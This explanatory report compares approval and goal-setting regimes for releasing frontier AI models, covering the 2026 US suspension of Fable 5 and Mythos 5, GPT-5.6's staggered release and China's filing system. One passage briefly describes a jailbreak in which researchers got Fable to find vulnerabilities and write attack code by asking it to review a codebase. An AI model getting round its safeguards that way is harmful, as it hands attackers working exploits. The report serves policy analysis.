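# Approving Each Frontier AI Release or Setting Goals for Developers

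## What it means to approve a release or to set a goal

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws often define them by the computing power used to train them. The developer, the company that trains the model, normally decides when to release it and to whom. Governments can regulate release in two broad ways. A public authority can examine each model and permit or refuse its release, as drug regulators do with medicines. Or the authority can set goals, thresholds and penalties, leave the release decision to the developer, and hold the developer responsible for the consequences.

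Whoever decides whether to release a finished model needs a test to decide by, but that test is easy to neglect. In July 2026, after US export controls had kept a model from the developer Anthropic off the market for weeks, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, complained that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. An authority can have the power to block a release without a settled idea of when to use it. Developers can be just as unsure, and where they make the decision, their own idea of "safe enough" applies until something goes wrong.

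### What counts as a release

Developers deploy most frontier models in steps, starting with internal deployment, which is out of public view. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define this as making a system available for use only inside the organisation that built it. The company's staff already use the model for real work at this point, such as writing code or analysing data. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it, and that Anthropic's staff used successive snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still in the late stages of training.

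An internal version of a model can be riskier than the one customers get. Developers often keep "helpful-only" variants for research, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal system change company code or launch training runs. Customers, outside researchers and journalists regularly produce evidence about a public product, but Kwon and Casper point out that nothing comparable exists for an internal one. They add that internal systems tend to change continuously, without numbered versions that an inspector could assess. A rule that takes effect when a model reaches the market does not cover this internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers the gap serious because the most advanced future systems will run first inside the companies that make them.

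Sometimes the developer next gives access to selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group instead of the public, saying the model was so good at finding software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

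*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to work out when such a head start helps. The developer first decides who gets the model and when. A defender and an attacker then race over each software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for a patch and work backwards from it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it, which takes longer. If both sides receive the model on the same day, both speed up, but the defender still has more to do. Withholding the model from everyone leaves the existing imbalance in place. Early access gives the defender a lead, and in the paper's calibration a limited period of it is the developer's best choice, even after accounting for the drawbacks of delaying public release. The capability figures in that calibration come from a panel of language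 models, so the finding that early access helps is more trustworthy than the length of any particular period. If that finding is right, a government that only approves or rejects a release leaves out the order in which people get access, which for cyberattacks may matter more than the approval itself.

Customers usually use a publicly released model by sending requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can still add safeguards, watch for misuse or switch the model off. It loses those options once it publishes the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone can then copy the file and remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer can't recall it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Blocking a closed model may therefore delay public access to similar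 capabilities by only some months, unless the government can also stop others from publishing the weights of a comparable model.

The product also changes after release. According to the notices listed with Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, became unavailable, returned to some US organisations with government approval, and was succeeded by versions 5.1 and 5.2, all within a short time.

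### The approval regime

Under an approval regime, a firm may not release a product until a public authority has approved it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, whose title refers to the US Food and Drug Administration, argue that the core of such a regime is the link between the authority's power to require tests and its power to refuse the product based on the results. President Biden's 2023 executive order lacked that link, because it required developers to report certain test results but gave no official the power to block a release.

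Making market access depend on approval changes how firms behave. A company follows the regulator's testing methods because it cannot sell its product without results the regulator accepts. It also tends to test more than it otherwise would, since the regulator's standard is usually higher than its own. A company with more products in development also has reason to stay in good standing with a regulator whose approval it will need again. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with fines, which a rich technology company can budget for as a cost of doing business.

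A regulator can require approval at several points. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring it for training, for releasing weights and for opening access through a programming interface. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal modelled on aircraft certification, would require it at more than one point. A developer planning to train a model above a threshold of computing power would need authorisation to start. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions of lawful deployment. The first difficulty the proposal acknowledges is that a developer might deploy a model without permission, for instance internally.

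Carpenter and Ezell point out that an approved drug remains the same molecule, while an AI model's behavior can change after approval, a problem that better enforcement would not solve. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose, can change what a model does, and so can scaffolding, the surrounding software through which it uses tools or works in many steps. Requiring a new approval for every such change would leave the authority with an endless queue, but requiring none would let the model in use become different from the one it approved. Any workable scheme therefore has to specify which changes require a new approval.

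### The goal-setting regime

Under a goal-setting regime, the authority states a result or a duty, and the firm chooses how to meet it and answers for failure. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), the standard classification of the options, sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Detailed technical rules apply when the firm acts, and they prescribe equipment or steps. Performance targets, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, apply to the output and leave the means open. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them.

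American meat plants work under a management-based rule. Each plant writes a plan that identifies the points in its process where contamination could enter and sets a limit for each. It then monitors those points and records what it does when a reading exceeds the limit. The plan does not need approval, but inspectors can read it and the records, take their own samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate or contaminated food leaves the plant. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires much less. Firms must draw up a plan for using fewer toxic substances and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they do not have to carry it out.

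Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance targets work if the authority can measure the output at reasonable cost, and that technical rules work if firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, the firm's knowledge is most valuable and the case for management-based rules is strongest. Frontier AI appears to meet neither condition. Its developers are few, but their technology changes month by month, and a government cannot measure the output it cares about most, the absence of a catastrophe, until one occurs. A firm that knows more than the authority can, however, write a plan that looks thorough and costs it little. Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to neglect expensive plans unless the regulator can make them plan adequately and follow through.

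### Forms between the two

Some management-based rules combine planning with approval by requiring the authority to accept the firm's plan before work begins. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can serve as such a plan. Another intermediate form is notice with a waiting period, in which the firm tells the authority what it intends to release and may go ahead if the authority has not objected by a fixed date. For example, according to *Certified Safe*, the American drug statute of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress lengthened the period to 180 days in 1962. The length matters because an authority that cannot finish its tests in time cannot make effective use of its power to refuse.

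Under an emergency power to stop a product, the developer releases on its own judgement, and the authority steps in afterwards if evidence of danger appears. This power suits a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it does almost nothing about weights that people have already downloaded.

Governments can also move along the scale over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a path that starts with notice of large training runs, adds a compulsory risk assessment, and may end with advance approval of the run. Sharing safety tests could also grow into a "release gate", where regulators authorise deployment or require more tests and safeguards.

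Approving each release and setting goals for developers differ in who decides on a release, when the authority acts, what evidence it has, and who bears the consequences of a mistake.

| Form | Who decides on release | When the authority acts | Main evidence | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The authority | Before release | Required tests on that model | Developer and would-be users after a wrong refusal; the public after a wrong approval |
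| Notice with a waiting period | The developer, unless the authority objects in time | Before release, against a deadline | The developer's file and whatever the authority can check | The public, if the deadline passes first; the developer, for the delay |
| Detailed technical rules | The developer, within the rules | When it writes the rules, then at inspection | Whether practice matches the rule | The public if the rule is out of date; the developer if it is useless |
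| Performance targets | The developer | After it measures results | Measured outcomes | The public first, then the developer through penalties |
| Required management plan | The developer | When it reviews plans and records | The developer's own hazard analysis, sometimes with an audit | The public first, then the developer if the plan was poor or ignored |
| Emergency stop | The developer at first, then the authority | After release | Incidents and new test results | The public for harm before the stop; developer and users if the stop was needless |

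### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides on a release can make two mistakes, releasing a dangerous model or blocking a safe one. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting apply statistical terms to the equivalent mistakes in drug regulation. Approving a bad product is a Type I error, and rejecting or delaying a good one is a Type II error. Their example of a Type I error is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that its maker withdrew in 2004 and that an FDA epidemiologist linked to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Their example of a Type II error is the late arrival of beta-blockers in the United States. One critic blamed the delay for more than 10,000 deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting note that he didn't use a rigorous statistical method to reach that figure.

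There are reasons to expect an approving authority to lean towards blocking releases. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page hostile to the agency, gives the usual one: the victims of a bad drug can be identified and may appear on television, while the people whom a withheld drug would have saved never learn of it. The page adds that wrongly approving a drug is a self-correcting error, because the harm comes to light, but wrongly refusing one is not. For AI, whether that second argument holds depends on the kind of release. A developer can withdraw a hosted model once harm appears, but nobody can recall published weights, even if releasing them was a mistake.

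Vioxx also shows that a regulator can still approve a product it should have refused. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and chooses whether to run another experiment, submit the product or give up. Approving a product of quality *x* is worth *x* to the firm and *x* − *k* to the regulator, where *k* is the regulator's extra caution. The threat of refusal deters firms from submitting the worst products, but the regulator still can't identify those just short of its standard, and approved products often exactly meet the minimum. When testing is short, the model predicts more wrongful approvals for firms that can experiment cheaply, usually large ones. The pattern reverses when testing is long. FDA data on new drugs consistently supported these predictions. If the result carries over to AI, an authority that spends weeks on models from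 very large developers should worry about approving too many as well as too few.

Goal-setting tends to favour release because the developer gains the revenue and a lead over its rivals, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never dealt with the company. *Certified Safe* calls this mismatch a market failure. Penalties can narrow it if they are large and someone can trace the harm to its source. Developers do not always choose release, however. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public on its own judgement.

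### The licensing debate of 2023

The modern argument over AI licences took shape in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group of 24 from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called for safety standards, reporting that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and some means of securing compliance. Their options for compliance ranged from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority with powers to punish, to a government licence to deploy a model and perhaps to develop one. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they feared that requiring licences for the models of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the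 risk. They considered a development licence because thieves can steal a model before its release and because internal use blurs the line between developing and deploying. They also warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that an agency short of expertise may end up serving the industry it regulates.

Others asked for a licensing agency more directly. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he wanted an FDA-like regime for AI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also called for licensing. *Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the supporters of approval. Microsoft published a licensing proposal, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan legislative framework. The public seemed receptive. Anderljung and colleagues cite a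 January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent favoured advance approval for certain AI systems, and an April 2023 survey that found 70 per cent support. Libertarian writers quickly opposed the idea, and academic critics described its limits. A year later, Carpenter and Ezell thought that the comparison with drug regulation had so far relied mostly on vague metaphors, with little attention to what the FDA's power of approval needs in order to work.

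## The United States in 2026: suspension and review without a licensing law

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to get permission before it releases a frontier model. In June 2026 the government still forced two models off the market three days after their release, using an export-control power that Congress had not written with chatbots in mind. It also asked another developer to hold back a release for about two weeks, and the developer agreed. An executive order from the same month expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

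### From "proven safe" to a voluntary review

Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public alarmed officials in Washington. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order that would allow such models to be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

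Not everyone in the administration liked the comparison. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), the White House chief of staff reportedly played down the remark. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser until March, argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months regardless of what American companies did. He wanted the government to harden American computer systems instead of constraining American developers.

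The draft order would have given the government 90 days to review a model before launch, but it already ruled out mandatory licensing. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. Görgen, relying on the Washington Post, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to Trump in the preceding hours. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that several invited chief executives could not attend. Both accounts may be true, but a scheduling problem would not explain why the text changed. When Trump signed the order on 2 June, the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

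### How Executive Order 14409 works

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects secret government networks. The NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test a model's abilities in hacking and cyber defence. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting other officials. Developers learn of the assessments only "as appropriate".

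The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before public release as many news reports said, so the public could wait considerably longer. The framework covers the order in which people get access, but officials do not have to reach a decision when the 30 days end, and the developer does not need one.

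A further clause bars anyone from reading that section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under that section. The order's general provisions preserve every power that other laws give government departments, and the order gives developers no right they could enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore use a different statute against a model ten days later without contradicting the order's wording.

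Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, objected that only part of the scheme was voluntary. In a post quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), he pointed out that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot see or contest the test the NSA uses to label it. He is right about the label, although the order itself does not require a labeled model's developer to do anything. The label becomes a burden if officials treat it as a reason to use some other power.

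The voluntary design also has the opposite weakness, that a dangerous model could escape scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists ways this could happen: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also deals mainly with cybersecurity. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party two days before the suspension of his company's models. He wanted the tests to cover biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks, as well as cybersecurity.

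### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the voluntary framework's deadline. Both used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few vetted partners for defensive work.

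At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

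The rule applied to foreigners, but it reached users inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. Citizens and lawful residents are not foreign persons, so in principle Anthropic could have kept serving them. But the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its own foreign employees also lost access.

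The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for something. Officials can send one quickly because few people have to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

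It is doubtful whether the power extends this far. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, while a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government's best reply is probably that access alone can leak part of the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay argues that the rules on ordinary software count against this reply, because they exclude finished programs from deemed exports even though anyone with enough patience can work out the source code from a finished program.

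The department's choice of regulation was also odd. The department cited a section on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to every foreign national and did not identify the military use it feared. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the published list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that the models and their answers are informational material, which some trade laws protect from control.

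Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), written the same day, said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a codebase and fix any flaws. The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used such a technique to make Fable identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, and told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

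Anthropic then tested whether Fable had given the researchers anything they could not get elsewhere. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also tested whether eight models could reproduce the attack code, and all of them did, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its comparison is specific enough to check, whereas Kessler, in S&P Global's account of the hearing, referred to an evaluation without giving its findings.

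The government relaxed the restriction in stages. A letter of 26 June allowed organisations named in an annex, and their foreign employees, to receive Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed blocked, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to give designated officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for government research.

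On the published evidence, the suspension looks like a Type II error, meaning that it blocked a product that was safe enough to sell. Fable's safeguards were imperfect, but the flaw that officials acted on gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts either did not share the alarm of the officials who sent the letter or later came to doubt it. The episode also showed that an emergency stop can work within hours on a model that runs on the developer's servers.

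### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

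OpenAI agreed but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The initial group was about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Officials approved customers case by case, but TechSpot could not establish what criteria they used (*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, 2026). The preview began on 26 June. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and the company set it for 9 July.

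OpenAI's results give some support to the officials' reasoning. On one test of writing exploits, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as much text. It also found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, though it did not build a complete working attack by itself. Asking for a short head start for defenders was a reasonable response to such a model. Still, this was approval in practice, since officials tested a particular model, decided who could have it, and then cleared it for everyone else. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models.

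### A framework that nobody outside could read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later the White House invited the developers to a briefing, and until then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. This was strange, because the order had told officials to design the framework "with AI developers".

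The public knows parts of the White House vetting plan from leaks. It exempts open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying what three unnamed sources told Axios, adds that models under review sit in secure environments and that the developer's own staff can make only limited use of them for 30 days. If that second-hand detail is accurate, it matters a great deal because it would extend the review to internal deployment.

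Twenty-eight organisations from left and right, including the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for security reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller developers at a disadvantage and make it easier for the industry to capture its regulator. The exemption for open models addresses part of this complaint, but it does not help a small company that sells access to a closed model. The White House had still not released the document on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

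### The dispute over discretion

The Cato Institute, the Center for Data Innovation and five senators are among the critics of these interventions. They object to unpublished criteria, political discretion and the risk of driving customers to Chinese models. Third Way, a centrist think tank, supports mandatory vetting but wants the review to be lawful, time-limited and reversible.

The complaint about unpublished criteria is the best supported. Anthropic could not have known that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a recall, since no official had announced such a standard and, by the company's account, every developer's safeguards would fail it. The government could publish its thresholds and still keep its testing methods secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) observes that export rules have for decades used public measures, such as the key length of encryption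 or the performance of computer hardware, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A developer could likewise know which categories of hacking ability would bring a review without seeing the test questions. A published list would leave some discretion, because somebody would still have to judge whether a model had a listed ability, but it would give the developer a basis for disputing the decision.

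The charge of political discretion is harder to settle. The Cato Institute calls the arrangement licensing in disguise and expects retaliation against companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests. Anthropic was a plausible target because it was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. But its case does not fit the prediction well, because it had not refused testing and had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Officials also restricted OpenAI two weeks later for a similar stated reason, which suggests that they were worried about the capability and not only about the company. Yet they sent OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic a binding order after its launch, and no published rule explains the difference.

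Later statements by officials support Cato's broader point about coercion. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order. In October a senior Pentagon official made a similar point, as shown by the headline of Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026). A review is voluntary only in a narrow sense if officials publicly link refusal to a power the government has already used to shut down a competitor. Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that policy was being made through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

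Görgen is also concerned about the choice of reviewer. A civilian regulator such as the FDA takes public comment on its rules, and its decisions can be challenged in court, while the NSA works in secret by default. An intelligence agency also has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers, so early access serves its operations as well as public safety. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for the agencies not to have such access. That is a good reason to let the NSA see a model early, but not to let it decide which models need review.

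Anthropic's comparison supports the critics' argument about Chinese models, because Kimi K2.7 could do what officials had objected to in Fable. The shutdown therefore did not keep that ability from anyone, and it gave foreign customers a reason to look for a supplier that the US government could not cut off. Some of those customers were allied governments, which Hendrix reports had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. This does not show that many customers left, however. Nineteen days is a short time for a large organisation to change suppliers, and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models remained available throughout. The argument would be stronger against long or frequent suspensions than against this one.

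The summer's events met Third Way's conditions only in part. Both restrictions proved reversible and ended within 30 days, but no rule required either outcome, and the legality of the first restriction is doubtful. Even the executive order's time limit is hard to apply, because it is unclear when a review begins. By 9 July, the review of GPT-5.6 had lasted 13 days counting from the limited preview, but more than 27 counting from OpenAI's talks with officials, which began before 12 June. De Mooy would set a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and stated its reasons. She also wants published criteria for choosing trusted partners and an appeal to a different authority. Allowing release by default would put pressure on the government to finish its tests, but a harmful model could be released if the testers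 were short of staff.

In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Cato dislikes the drug regulator's methods but concedes that they would be better than the present arrangement, because such an agency has to give public reasons and hear appeals. Several bills would put some form of review into law.

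### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September the administration moved closer to goal-setting when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during both training and deployment. An internal team would make sure these controls worked, an independent external auditor would assess them, and an independent board committee would receive reports and see that problems were fixed.

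The accord is broader than the executive order. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and it applies while a model is still in training. But it has no penalties, and Trump described it as "morally binding". It also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

The White House task force responsible for carrying out the accord adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It later met the six signatories to set dates, which are listed in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards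 for their internal controls, and each will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

On this timetable, the auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against, and the companies being audited will have a large part in writing those standards. American meat plants also write their own plans, but the accord gives no official the powers that meat inspectors have. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company's board has to decide what to do.

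## China: registration before a public launch

China has the only large system in which officials clear each AI service before the public may use it. Its legal basis is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for generative AI services), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August. Article 17 applies to any service with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation", which in practice includes most chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

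Under China's older rules on recommendation algorithms, filing is close to a formality, because a provider has ten working days after launch to send in its details. For generative AI, the regulator added a separate and heavier procedure. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, describes it as a filing for going live, and the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau calls it an entry procedure. Although it is called a filing, it is an approval regime in this report's terms.

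### Who has to file

The Measures cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Internal deployment therefore needs no clearance, which is the gap Kwon and Casper describe.

Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a lawyers' guide, describes two routes for a service that does reach the public. A company that trains its own model, or runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers under its own name, normally has to file with the national regulator. A company that only sends requests to a model already on file registers its app with the local internet office, which is simpler. Writing prompts for the model or connecting it to a document database does not usually change the route. Substantial fine-tuning can, but no public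 rule sets a threshold. The guide suggests looking at whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do materially different things, and whether the company now controls it independently.

It is also unclear whether services sold only to businesses count as public. *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, reports two readings. One is that a closed group of named corporate customers is not "the public", and the other is that a standard product any business can buy is a public service.

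Article 20 also directs the regulator to have non-compliant services from abroad blocked. Most foreign companies avoid this barrier by using a Chinese model. Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant, for example, runs on a ByteDance model, although Siemens filed its own model in December 2025. Two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services and told their makers that they lacked the necessary Chinese permits, according to 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

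### How a filing proceeds

The developer first tests its service against a national standard, then assembles a file describing where the model came from, what data went into it, what it can do, and how the company controls its content and other risks. The developer submits the file to the provincial or municipal internet office. Shanghai companies, for instance, submit to the municipal office (Mok, 2024, *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). The local office forwards the file to the national regulator, which publishes a filing number for each service whose filing succeeds. The provider must display that number and the model's name in the product.

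Officials also test the model themselves. According to NBC Chicago's summary of a July 2024 Financial Times report, local officials ask the model a range of questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and review its training data and safety processes. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a special team did the audit in the company's conference room. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the employee as saying that the company failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, asked its peers what to change, and passed on the second attempt after months.

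China publishes its risk categories but not the questions officials ask, which is roughly what De Mooy proposed for the United States. The Hangzhou company's experience suggests that even with published categories, developers still have to guess if officials won't explain a failure, though this is one anonymous account from before the current standard.

The process has probably become faster since. In February 2026 Beijing officials said that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Apple seems to have waited much longer. Its filing number, given in etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026), contains the digits 20250616, and the company completed the filing on 8 July 2026. If those digits are the date the application entered the system, the process took nearly 13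 months. The regulator may have been slow to open the whole category, rather than delaying Apple because of its nationality. UDN's *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了* lists seven on-phone services that the regulator announced together, including those of Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung.

The regulator's notices list the services that completed the procedure but don't say how many failed or withdrew, so nobody outside the government can calculate a refusal rate. Many refusals are probably visible only as delays, since a company can correct its model and try again.

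### The pass marks

The Chinese authorities issued the current version of the standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it, alongside a research institute of the police ministry, so some of the largest applicants helped write the standard used to assess them.

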